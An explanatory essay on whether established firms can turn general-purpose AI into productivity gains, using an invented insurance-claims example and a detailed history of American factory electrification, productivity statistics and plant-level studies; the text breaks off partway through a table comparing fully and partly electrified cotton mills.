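# Can established firms make productive use of AI? The evidence and the comparison with factory electrification

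## The question, the terms and the comparison with electricity

Many large firms are adding general-purpose AI to procedures they designed before such systems existed. General-purpose AI means systems, such as chatbots, that can read, write and reason across many kinds of office work. Economists and managers disagree about whether this will make the firms more productive. People who urge patience usually point to electric power, which reached American factories in the 1880s but did not sharply raise their measured productivity until the 1920s.

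An insurance claim illustrates the disagreement. In this invented example, a homeowner reports water damage to a large insurer. An intake clerk spends 20 minutes opening a file and typing in the details. A checker spends 60 minutes comparing the claim with the policy and looking for signs of fraud. A claims handler takes 30 minutes to draft a decision, a supervisor takes 20 to approve it, and the finance department takes 20 to pay. The work takes two and a half hours in total, but the homeowner waits twelve working days because the file spends nearly all of that time in queues.

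Now the insurer gives the claims handler an AI tool that halves the drafting time. Each claim takes 15 fewer minutes of work, a 10 percent reduction, but the homeowner still waits about twelve days. The supervisor's queue may even grow if drafts arrive faster than the supervisor can read them.

If the insurer instead rebuilt the process, the 15 minutes saved on drafting would hardly matter. The online form could collect photographs and the policy number at the outset, and software could compare the claim with the policy while the homeowner is still typing. The software could then draft a decision and pay any undisputed claim under $1,000 without a signature, while staff review a sample afterwards. An AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps like this, with little human direction in between, is called an AI agent. One employee could handle each disputed claim from start to finish.

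Handling the claim is a bureaucratic process, meaning a sequence of office steps that runs on written rules, hand-offs and sign-offs. Process redesign means changing the order, ownership or number of those steps rather than speeding up one of them. The insurer is a legacy firm, or incumbent, meaning an established firm that built its procedures, systems and job structure before the new technology arrived. An entrant is a new firm or plant that can design its work around the technology from the start.

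Redesign also costs money that never shows up on the AI vendor's bill. The insurer has to clean up its policy records, retrain the checkers, write a rule about who answers for a wrong payment, and connect the new software to the old payment system. Economists call this complementary investment: spending on training, data, software, layout or reorganisation without which the new technology yields little. Part of it falls on the incumbent alone, since an entrant has no old claims system to convert and no supervisors whose job is to approve drafts. A cost of that lopsided kind is a switching barrier. (The entrant has troubles of its own, starting with the lack of customers.)

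### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. If the claims office employs 20 people for 40 hours a week each, it has 800 hours, enough to settle 320 claims at two and a half hours each. Its labour productivity is 320 ÷ 800, or 0.4 claims per hour. With the drafting tool, the same 320 claims need only 720 hours, so productivity rises by 11 percent to 0.44 claims per hour.

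That gain appears only if the insurer cuts the 80 spare hours or finds other useful work for them. Faster drafting does not increase the number of claims, which depends on how many pipes burst. If the same 20 people stay for the same 40 hours and settle the same 320 claims, labour productivity stays at 0.4 claims per hour.

Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs together, mainly labour and capital. Suppose an hour of work costs the insurer $50, so that labour costs $40,000 a week, and that equipment, software and office space cost another $10,000. Labour is then 80 percent of the total and capital 20 percent. Economists weight the growth of each input by its share of cost and subtract the result from the growth of output:

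growth in total factor productivity ≈ growth in output − (0.8 × growth in labour) − (0.2 × growth in capital)

If the AI system costs $4,000 a week, capital rises by 40 percent, hours fall by 10 percent and output stays the same. Labour productivity rises by 11 percent, but total factor productivity growth is 0 + 8 − 8 = 0, because the insurer has replaced $4,000 of labour with $4,000 of software.

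Whole economies can also raise output per hour without much growth in total factor productivity. In the United States between the 1830s and the 1880s, most of the growth in output per hour came from giving each worker more capital, and total factor productivity grew little, according to David (2000) in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. So a claim that AI has "raised productivity" is incomplete without the measure used.

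### Solow's remark and the electric precedent

The comparison with electricity began as an answer to a puzzle about computers. The economist Robert Solow gave the puzzle its best-known wording in July 1987, when he reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, for the *New York Times Book Review*. Cohen and Zysman argued that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to use it. They added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, since that would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. In *We'd better watch out*, Solow (1987) called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had happened, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

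David estimates that American growth in total factor productivity slowed from about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent between 1966 and 1989. Economists offered three kinds of explanation: the statistics missed real gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains were real but needed a long and expensive transition. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists one argument for the second explanation, that computers made up only a small share of the economy's output and capital stock, so nobody saw them "everywhere" in an economic sense.

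Measurement error cannot explain the whole slowdown. David made a generous correction for overstated inflation, which makes output growth look lower than it was, and assumed that the error began only after 1966. That still left a slowdown of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year. He preferred the slow transition as an explanation, though he thought each of the three explanations was partly right.

David, an economic historian at Stanford, had first made the case for a slow transition by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that turns mechanical motion into electric current. He presented it to the American Economic Association in 1990. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades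 for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. In a companion essay, *Computer and Dynamo*, David imagined people in 1900 saying that dynamos were to be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics". According to Devine (1983), steam engines still supplied around 80 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery at the turn of the century, and electric motors reached about 78 percent only in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after some three decades of annual growth below 1 percent, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). On this account, the delay arose largely because owners had little reason to scrap plants that still worked, and the big savings required new buildings, layouts and ways of organising work. Weak productivity figures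 for computers in 1990 might therefore mean only that the transition was at an early stage.

The puzzle has come back with AI in the computer's place. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described a "redux" of Solow's paradox some years before chatbots reached most offices. David's answer, though, closely resembles the argument that Solow called a cop-out, that the payoff depends on how well firms use the technology. Such an argument can be used to explain away any disappointing number for a very long time, so it is worth little without evidence of what firms are changing.

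### What makes a technology general-purpose

The precedent has some relevance to AI because many economists class both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies. The usual criteria come from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them, such a technology should spread to most sectors, get better and cheaper over time, and make it easier to invent new products and processes.

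The last criterion matters most for the comparison. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that improvements in the core technology make research in the user industries more productive. Electric motors reduced energy bills, but factory designers also used the flexibility of electric power to lay out better factories. For the insurer, the equivalent is a claims process that nobody could have run before.

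Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed a slightly different test in 1998, with four criteria: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, use in many different products and processes, and strong complementarities with existing or future technologies, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Their list of technologies that met the criteria included the waterwheel, steam, railways, lasers and the internet, as well as ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some entries might be parts of deeper breakthroughs.

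The historian Alexander Field made a sharper objection. The cotton gin had one purpose and large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly any effect on productivity, so he questioned what the term "general-purpose" identifies. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that the pen fails to qualify because it has close substitutes, whereas most modern equipment would stop working without electricity. They accept that other inventions can also have large effects and that the boundary is a matter of degree. They defend a long list because such technologies overlap and feed into one another, and nobody can study those interactions with only two or three examples. This seems a fair defence for theorists, but it is less help to anyone who wants to use the label for forecasting.

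Calling something a general purpose technology tells us less about its economic effects than people tend to assume. Bekar and colleagues deliberately keep productivity out of their definition. Lasers meet all of their criteria, yet they fitted into the existing economy and caused none of the upheaval that electricity did. Only the early formal models made a slump and then a surge inevitable, and later models drop that prediction. Even if AI met every criterion, we still wouldn't know what would happen to output at a given insurer.

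Researchers have not settled whether AI is a general-purpose technology. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025) finds that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, appears to be pervasive, improving and a source of further innovation, although the gains may not come at once. *From General Purpose Technology to Large Technical System* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) called the label premature, but it was written before chatbots spread. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) examines whether generative AI is more like the light bulb or the dynamo. The light bulb raised output per hour as people adopted it, but its contribution to growth faded once the market was full. A general-purpose technology such as the dynamo adds to growth for longer because it keeps leading to new inventions.

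### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI in large firms tend to mix up three questions: whether AI speeds up tasks, whether these firms turn the faster tasks into more output, and how long that takes. The answers can differ. At the imaginary insurer, AI speeds up drafting but output has not yet risen, and how long a rise would take depends on a redesign that may never happen.

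The easiest question to test is whether AI speeds up tasks. A firm can give the tool to some claims handlers, chosen at random, withhold it from the rest, and compare drafting times and errors. Random choice stops the keenest or ablest people from selecting themselves into the group with the tool. But everyone in such an experiment usually follows the same five steps under the same supervisor, so the result covers the 15 minutes and gives little evidence about the twelve days.

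To learn whether established firms produce more with AI, researchers need records of whole firms' sales, hours and capital before and after adoption. But firms don't adopt AI at random. Well-run firms may adopt early and would have grown faster anyway, which would make AI look more effective than it is. A firm halfway through an expensive redesign, on the other hand, can look worse than one that has done nothing. Surveys of executives and employees are broader and faster, and can include people's reasons, but they collect opinions, sometimes from the people who bought the software. A post-mortem of an abandoned project can show which step failed, but not how often projects fail, since most firms have no reason to publish their failures. Theory can identify conditions under which speeding up one step doesn't raise total output, such as when a supervisor has a backlog, but it can't establish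 how many firms meet those conditions.

History is the main guide to how long reorganising around AI will take, because no large economy has yet finished doing it. Even the history of electricity does not give one number. David and Wright found that British factories electrified faster than American ones after the First World War and had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s, since a follower can copy what a pioneer had to work out. But the productivity gain was smaller than in America, with total factor productivity in British manufacturing growing by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright thought the history of electrification was a legitimate reason to call disappointment with computers premature, though not proof that a surge in productivity had to come. They warned that similar-looking statistics from two eras are more likely than not a coincidence.

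## How American factories electrified, 1883 to 1929

Statistics from the two eras may match by coincidence, so the comparison with electricity depends on what factory owners did with their motors. Devine (1983) reconstructed this in *From Shafts to Wires* from trade journals and the proceedings of engineering societies. Between about 1880 and 1930, American factories got power to their machines in four ways, and these overlapped for decades.

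### Steam engines and line shafts

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned the line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter rods called countershafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. To start a machine, the operator worked a clutch or pulled a lever that slid the belt from a loose pulley onto a driving one.

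Under this system, machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceilings. Fire could spread through these holes, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly "belt towers." All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. By contemporary estimates, turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken line shaft could stop every machine in a room.

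### One motor on the old shafts

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Most early motors produced less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger ones in 1885. Clothing, textile and printing firms were among the first buyers because they needed clean, steady power.

Most of these buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement beside the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Power now came over wires from a dam upriver, but the shafts, belts, clutches and rows of looms stayed as they were.

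This made sense at the time, though it looks unimaginative in hindsight. Owners knew the faults of their shafts and could get a motor's benefits by changing only the power source. Small steam engines wasted fuel, so small users often saved money by switching. Large plants usually didn't, because big engines were fairly efficient and electricity in bulk was expensive or unavailable. Large mills were drawn mainly by the chance to bring in power by wire from rivers too far away to reach conveniently by belt or cable. Few factories still used this arrangement by the end of the First World War, though one Maine shoe factory kept it until 1962.

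### Group drive

In 1891 the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding pointed out that driving the old shafts with a motor did not reduce friction, and that all the shafting still had to turn even when only a few machines were running. He proposed group drive, in which one motor turns a short shaft that serves a cluster of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large plant to use it. It had 43 motors and 5,260 feet of shafting in some 40 shops, or about 120 feet of shaft per motor.

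A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, shows why buyers began to choose separate motors for groups of machines. The owners built the mill in 1893 near a source of water power, then found it impractical to transmit power from the water wheels mechanically. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske both proposed generating current at the river and using large motors to turn the mill's line shafts. S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, instead proposed seventeen 65-horsepower motors, mounted on the ceiling, each driving its own group of machines. They would take up no floor space, spread less dirt and, because they ran on alternating current, give off no sparks that could ignite the lint in the air. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

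Group drive let an owner run one department overtime without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped one shop instead of the whole plant. It also gave owners more freedom in designing buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft. Many manufacturers also paid less for fire insurance because their buildings had fewer holes in the walls and floors.

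Within each group, though, the shaft and belts remained overhead. A group ran most efficiently when its machines had similar speeds and steady loads, but sometimes a different grouping suited the work better.

### Unit drive

Unit drive gives each machine its own motor, usually mounted on the machine, and eliminates the overhead shafts. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines because separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared motor. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor only has to cover their average load plus a margin, while separate motors must each cover the peak load of one machine. Savings from lighter buildings and the absence of shafting sometimes offset the expense of the extra capacity, but equipping a plant with unit drive usually cost somewhat more.

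The machines also had to change. Toolmakers had always built them with pulleys for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to take individual motors. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign of machine tools "with motor operation alone in view". A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

Nobody collected national figures on how many factories used group drive and how many used unit drive. Devine infers that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War, because engineers were still arguing for group drive in the 1920s, few earlier machines suited individual motors, and cheap power from utilities came late. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney of General Electric said only that individual drives "seem to predominate" in newly installed equipment. Devine's inference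 is sensible, but an important part of the usual account depends on it, namely that unit drive spread in the 1920s and productivity rose with it.

The figures for the source of power are firmer. Electric motors made up under 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, just under 25 percent in 1909, about 53 percent in 1919 and about 78 percent in 1929. These figures include both motors that turned old line shafts and motors attached to individual machines. American industry had therefore made half the switch from steam by 1919, though a great many machines still ran from belts.

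### Why cheaper power hardly mattered

Salesmen first sold electric drive as a way to save coal. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but the energy to drive machinery was usually only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the saving was usually about 0.1 to 0.75 percent of that cost. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times the power.

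The larger gains came from changes owners could make once the shafts were gone. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that parts didn't have to cross the building and come back between operations. At the US Government Printing Office, unit drive made room for forty more presses in the same floor area. Overhead cranes could reach parts of the plant that belts had blocked. This mattered because, according to one speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895, getting heavy pieces in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting them. Workers could take portable power tools to large workpieces that were hard to move. If a motor failed, only one machine stopped.

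Unit drive also kept machines at a steady speed, whereas belts had slipped and made the speed vary with the load. The shops became brighter and cleaner without oil dripping from above. Owners could extend a building without rehanging shafts, which the historian E. B. Kapstein considers the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut changed over. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, emphasise that a factory without heavy shafting to support could be a lighter, single-storey structure with materials flowing through it in a line. A survey of manufacturers by Harry Jerome found that many rearranged factories had cut the cost of moving materials.

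The gain to a typical plant is hard to estimate. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports and said that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes by more, without extra space, machines or workers.

This evidence is weak. The manufacturers estimated their own gains, and satisfied customers were probably more likely than disappointed ones to report their results at a technical meeting. Nobody compared their plants with similar ones that had kept their shafts. An owner who moved every machine may have changed the products, the foremen or the pay system in the same year, and a plant with idle machines would produce more from the same floor space when orders rose. Crocker was also speaking of electric driving in general, so his figure does not show the effect of unit drive alone. At most, the reports show that some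 early adopters were pleased, for reasons that make engineering sense.

### The jump in the national figures

The national figures are much better evidence of a large change, though not of its cause. According to the economist John Kendrick's figures, which Devine reproduces, manufacturing output rose by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929, while hours of work fell by 5 percent and capital grew by only 8 percent. Output per unit of capital had halved between 1879 and 1919, but it rose by about half over the next decade.

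David and Wright show that the jump in total factor productivity growth, from under 1 percent a year to over 5, was broad, with growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. The exception was transportation equipment, which includes cars, and only because its growth had already been exceptional in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger compared productivity growth that rises across the whole economy to yeast, and growth that appears in scattered places to mushrooms. David and Wright conclude that growth in the 1920s was yeast-like, which points to causes that many industries shared.

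One objection is that the surge of the 1920s may have been partly a rebound from unusually low productivity in the previous decade, which included the First World War. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, recalculated the whole record with a better allowance for workers' rising education. This lowers the estimates, because some of the growth that Kendrick had counted as productivity came from better-schooled workers. They found that in the six industries where productivity growth had fallen most sharply between the 1900s and the 1910s, it rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points in the 1920s, which looks like a rebound.

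It is probably not the main explanation. David and Wright also found that the trend growth of labour productivity in manufacturing rose from 1.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1 percent between 1919 and 1929. The jump remains in the recalculated figures, in which productivity growth sped up in 18 of 19 manufacturing industries between the 1910s and the 1920s.

| Period | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery, start to end | Growth in manufacturing total factor productivity per year, David and Wright | Same measure, Bakker and colleagues |
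|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | under 5% to 25% | 0.7% (average for 1889–1909) | 0.7% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Productivity hardly changed in the 1910s, when the electric share rose by 28 points, but surged in the 1920s, when the share rose by 25 points. If every conversion had raised output by a quarter with the same inputs, as the engineers' reports suggest, the conversions of the 1910s would have added about 0.7 percent a year to manufacturing productivity. Either a typical conversion raised output by far less than that, or the war offset the gain. The first explanation fits the 1910s, when owners mostly bought motors for group drive.

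### Why it took so long

David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. One is the price and supply of electricity. Until about 1914, most factories that used electric motors made their own current. Utilities then built large central stations, linked them over wider areas and escaped much of the regulation by individual towns. Between 1914 and 1917, their prices began to fall substantially relative to other prices. In 1909, 64 percent of factory motor capacity ran on electricity generated on site. By 1919, 57 percent ran on purchased power.

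They give more weight to the other reason, which is that the old plants still worked. Many owners added motors to what they had, which increased their capital without removing the shafts or changing the flow of work. Devine reports that utilities had less success selling to firms that already generated their own electricity than to firms building new factories, since few manufacturers would write off equipment early. Utilities also found that customers needed help, because gains from unit drive did not come automatically. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation free of charge.

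If expensive power was the main obstacle, owners of old plants were sensibly waiting for the price to fall, and owners of new plants would have waited too. If old buildings and equipment were the obstacle, established firms had a handicap that newcomers lacked. The national figures can't separate these explanations very well, because cheap power and the investment boom that paid for new factories both arrived only a few years before the surge. David and Wright suspect that the war also held back investment in unit drive, leaving more to catch up on in the 1920s.

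### What else changed in the 1920s

David and Wright warn against a purely technological explanation. More than a million immigrants a year arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914. The First World War stopped the flow, and legislation in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to the general price level, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often.

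Higher wages alone would normally lead firms to use more machinery per worker, which raises output per worker and lowers output per unit of capital. In the 1920s the two tended to rise together, industry by industry. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 major industry groups, whereas it had risen in all 17 in the 1900s. In *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics* (1999), David and Wright call this reversal in capital productivity the proximate source of the productivity surge. They also found that capital productivity rose more in industries that had electrified more, and that this link strengthened over the decade.

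Their explanation combines the two changes. A fast, continuous flow of materials made an unreliable worker more costly, which favoured steadier, better-paid staff. Separate motors also gave workers more room to specialise and use their own judgement. Heavy investment in new plants let owners change the buildings and the jobs together. Other innovations arrived at about the same time, including continuous chemical processing and Ford's assembly line, which Ford willingly explained to other manufacturers. The history is persuasive, but with so many changes overlapping, American data alone are unlikely to give a clean estimate of electricity's own effect.

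### The same motors in Britain and Japan

Britain offers a partial test, because it had similar motors and a similar rise in wages but different institutions. British manufacturing productivity grew 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 percent between 1873 and 1913. Capital needed per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group, reversing a trend that went back to 1856. The timing also fits cheap power as an explanation. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, most of the national grid was completed between 1929 and 1933, and manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before.

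But the British acceleration was 1.3 percentage points, compared with more than 4 in America. Wage growth can't explain the difference, since manufacturing wages rose by about 4.5 percent a year relative to wholesale prices in both countries between 1913 and 1924. David and Wright suggest that American firms had long experience dealing with expensive labour, and that American high schools produced workers who could quickly learn new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships declined and nothing adequate replaced them. Britain also had other problems, including an overvalued pound and lost export markets. A comparison of only two countries with this many differences can make their explanation plausible but can't confirm it.

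In Japan, small electric motors allowed many small workshops to mechanise without ever using steam power, and by 1930 the country's factories had electrified more completely than America's. Ryoshin Minami's estimates show total factor productivity in manufacturing growing by 4.3 percent a year in the 1920s, about twice the rate before or after. An older set of estimates, however, shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the surrounding years. David and Wright have a good reason to prefer Minami's figures, which adjust for hours and for how fully firms used their capital, but the parallel with America depends on that choice.

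Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, assembled data on electricity use in manufacturing for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. The gains varied widely between economies, which suggests that the American 1920s were a favourable case.

### How much of the surge was electricity?

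David linked about half of a five-percentage-point rise in manufacturing productivity growth to the spread of secondary electric motors, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his 1990 paper. Secondary motors are a rough measure of unit drive.

Bakker and colleagues repeated the exercise with their own productivity figures and more industries. They first calculated the direct contribution of electrical machinery and electric utilities, the two industries at the centre of electrification, by multiplying each one's productivity growth by its share of the private economy. The total was 0.07 percentage points a year for the 1920s. They then looked for spillovers, meaning productivity gains that electricity brought to its users beyond what they paid for. They tested whether productivity accelerated more in manufacturing industries that added more motor power per hour of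 work. It did, and the link implied another 0.16 points a year.

The total is 0.23 points out of 1.63, or about 14 percent of productivity growth in the whole private economy. Manufacturing was only about a quarter of that economy, so the spillovers come to roughly 0.6 points a year within manufacturing. Productivity there was growing by 4.7 percent a year, so the spillovers' share of that growth is well short of David's estimate of half.

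The method could understate or overstate electricity's effect. Because it compares industries, it would miss any gain that reached all of them equally. But an industry with booming sales might have bought many motors and become more productive for unrelated reasons, and the estimate would count that gain as an effect of the motors. Bakker and colleagues ask readers to treat the spillover results with caution. Still, the estimate makes it hard to claim that electricity alone produced the growth of the 1920s.

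Bakker and colleagues give most of the credit to the American economy's capacity for creative destruction, the process by which better firms and methods drive out worse ones. Richard Langlois makes much the same argument about the 1920s in a passage from his 2023 history of the corporation, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4323* (2023). The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against electricity's dominance, since nobody has measured creative destruction in the same way, and several of the examples come from the 1930s. The car industry is one of the better examples. Ford, whose factories had led the world in the new methods, saw its market share fall from 56 to 19 percent between 1921 and 1940, while General Motors' share rose from 12 to 48 percent. If Bakker and colleagues are right, some of the national gain came from customers moving to more productive firms. National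 totals don't separate that from the gains of old firms that learned to use their motors well.

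## What records of individual factories and mills show about the delay

A national average can hide whether factory owners waited decades to buy motors or bought them and then waited decades for the benefit. If 100 identical factories converted at a steady pace over 40 years, and each immediately gained 10 percent in output per worker, average output per worker would rise by about a quarter of a percent a year. An economist who had only the average might conclude that a factory needs 40 years to benefit from electricity, even though each one benefited as soon as it converted.

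Telling the two apart requires records of individual factories, which are scarce. The original returns that factories sent to the federal census between 1880 and 1929 have not survived. Economists have instead used published census tables for each industry in each city, a state labour department's reports on individual mills, and older census returns from when mills switched from water to steam power.

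### Power-hungry industries near hydroelectric plants

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) uses the city tables from 1890 to 1940. Its data cover 142 industries in 134 urban areas, between a third and a half of American manufacturing in most of those years.

Their design uses two facts. Some industries, such as ice making and flour milling, needed far more power than others per dollar of output, and early electricity was cheap only near its source, especially near hydroelectric plants. Fiszbein and colleagues mapped the hydroelectric plants of at least 1,000 horsepower that existed in 1912. They counted a county as near one if its centre lay within 70 kilometres, because lower prices and heavier electricity use both faded out at about that distance.

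One way to test the effect of cheap electricity is to compare how fast output per worker grew in an industry that used a lot of power in 1890, before motors spread, and in one that used little. If cheap electricity mattered, the first industry's lead in growth should be larger in a county near hydropower than in a county far from it. This comparison removes the effect of anything that helped an industry everywhere, such as a better machine, or a whole city, such as a good harbour.

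Fiszbein and colleagues found that, where hydropower was near, labour productivity grew faster in industries that needed more power. By 1900 it had grown about 4 percent faster in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use per unit of output than in one at the 25th, and by 1920 it had grown 10 to 11 percent faster. The gap then held until 1940. There was no such gap in 1880, before electric motors could have caused one.

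When Fiszbein and colleagues compared only power-hungry and other industries across the whole country, without separating counties, they found the familiar long lag, with no clear gain until 1930, 20 to 30 years later than in the first comparison. A national figure for flour milling, for example, averages mills with cheap power and mills without it, so it changes little until the second group can buy power too. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity, not the need to reorganise production.

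Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, industries that used a lot of power and were near hydropower had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of low-skilled production workers. From 1910 they also employed people in a wider range of occupations. These changes came quickly once power was cheap, rather than over decades as in the usual account.

The estimate for 1900 is the least secure. Electric motors still supplied little factory power then, and some of the plants on the 1912 map may not yet have existed. When Fiszbein and colleagues instead used the 44 plants listed in the 1900 census, their results became much noisier, though they still found a gain by 1920. The census also came only once a decade, so the data can't show how quickly gains appeared within a decade.

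The estimated effect also seems too large. Fiszbein and colleagues calculate that 1 percent more electric horsepower per unit of output led to 1.5 percent higher labour productivity. At that rate, a factory that doubled its electric power per unit of output would nearly triple its output per worker. Even the satisfied manufacturers in Crocker's summary reported much smaller gains. Either proximity to hydropower helped these industries in ways that electric horsepower doesn't capture, or the link between proximity and motor use is measured too imprecisely to support the calculation.

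The tables describe a county's industries, not its individual factories, and this is their most important limit for the question of established firms. If output per worker in a county's paper industry rose by 10 percent, the tables don't show whether the old mills improved or new mills opened and took their customers.

### What happened to jobs where firms were large

Fiszbein and colleagues also split their industries and counties by average firm size in 1890. Where firms were small, cheap electricity greatly increased output and employment but did not significantly change labour productivity until 1940. Where firms were large, labour productivity rose early and strongly, output grew less, employment grew little or fell, and the number of firms fell. Craftsmen and other middle-skilled workers fared worse mainly where firms were large. Across all firms, electricity seems to have created more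 jobs than it destroyed, though the new jobs paid less on balance.

The proposed explanation is that large firms faced less competition. When energy costs fall, a small firm has to cut its prices and sell more, while a large firm can hold its prices and keep the savings as profit.

This could be right, but it makes the productivity figures harder to interpret. The census recorded the value of output in dollars, not barrels or yards. If a small firm passes its savings on in lower prices, its output per worker rises by less in dollars than in barrels. If a large firm keeps its prices the same, the dollar figures include the whole gain. The difference between large and small firms may therefore partly reflect pricing, and it is weak evidence that large firms were better at using motors. Large firms also weren't necessarily old ones.

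### Why printing moved quickly

Price can't be the only reason for the delay, because industries in the same cities electrified at very different speeds. Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, studied urban transit, printing and paper making between 1880 and 1930. He identified when engineers found a workable electric solution to each industry's problem, then looked at adoption before and after. He found that long lags came from technical difficulty and that electrification was generally rapid once a solution existed.

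On this account, printing electrified early because engineers had solved its problems sooner. Electricity supplied most of the power in printing by 1900, and much of the industry switched quickly to unit drive. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that printers may have followed the example of the Government Printing Office, which changed over in 1895.

Printers seem to have benefited from electricity without a long delay. According to *Technological change and electrification in the printing industry, 1880-1930*, a technical report, output per worker and per unit of capital rose significantly while the industry was adopting electricity, and unit drive raised productivity further. Electric power also let small print shops mechanise. But the machines for composing type, making plates and printing were all improving over the same years, so the gains can't all be attributed to electric motors.

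Goldfarb's explanation and the price explanation are compatible, because a factory needed both a motor that suited its machines and a supply of current. Even a paper maker beside a dam needed a suitable motor. Both explanations place most of the delay before factories adopted electricity.

### Cotton mills before and after they converted

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) follows 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926 by linking reports on individual manufacturers published by the state's Department of Labor and Printing. The census tables don't track the same factories from year to year. Over the period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 percent.

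On average, electrified mills had 13 percent higher labour productivity and 12 percent higher total factor productivity than other mills, but this may be because better-run mills were the ones that converted. Damron therefore compared the change in each mill's productivity after it converted with the change over the same years in mills that did not convert. This removes the effect of any lasting advantage a mill had, such as a good site.

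The gains shrank only a little, to about 10 percent for labour productivity and 9 percent for total factor productivity. The margin of error is wide, running from about 1 percent to 17 percent for total factor productivity.

This estimate depends on mills that were already running on water or steam when their owners switched to electricity, because mills that opened with electricity have no earlier output for comparison. It is therefore some of the most direct evidence available that established firms could gain from the new technology. It also suggests that they gained within years rather than decades, since Damron's output figures cover only 1912 to 1926. However, the estimate would also include the effect of any other change an owner made at the same time.

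Damron then looked for the source of the gain. Converted mills had about 12 percent more horsepower and 7 percent more spindles (the rods that twist fibre into thread) per worker. They did not employ significantly fewer people, run more night shifts or make more expensive goods from each pound of cotton. The best-paid men earned about 4.5 percent more and the best-paid women about 3 percent more, while the lowest wages did not change.

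Extra machinery and power explain little of the rise in labour productivity, because total factor productivity, which already accounts for them, rose almost as much. Damron concludes that owners must have rearranged their machines so that material flowed better. This explanation is plausible and agrees with what engineers of the time wrote, but Damron reached it by elimination, since nobody recorded the floor plans.

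### Full and partial electrification

If rearranging the factory mattered, an owner who added a few motors and kept the steam engine should have gained less than one who switched entirely to electricity. About 71 percent of the electrified mills ran only on electricity, and the others combined it with steam or water.

| Compared with mills that used no electricity | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
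|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | about 11% higher | about 11% higher |
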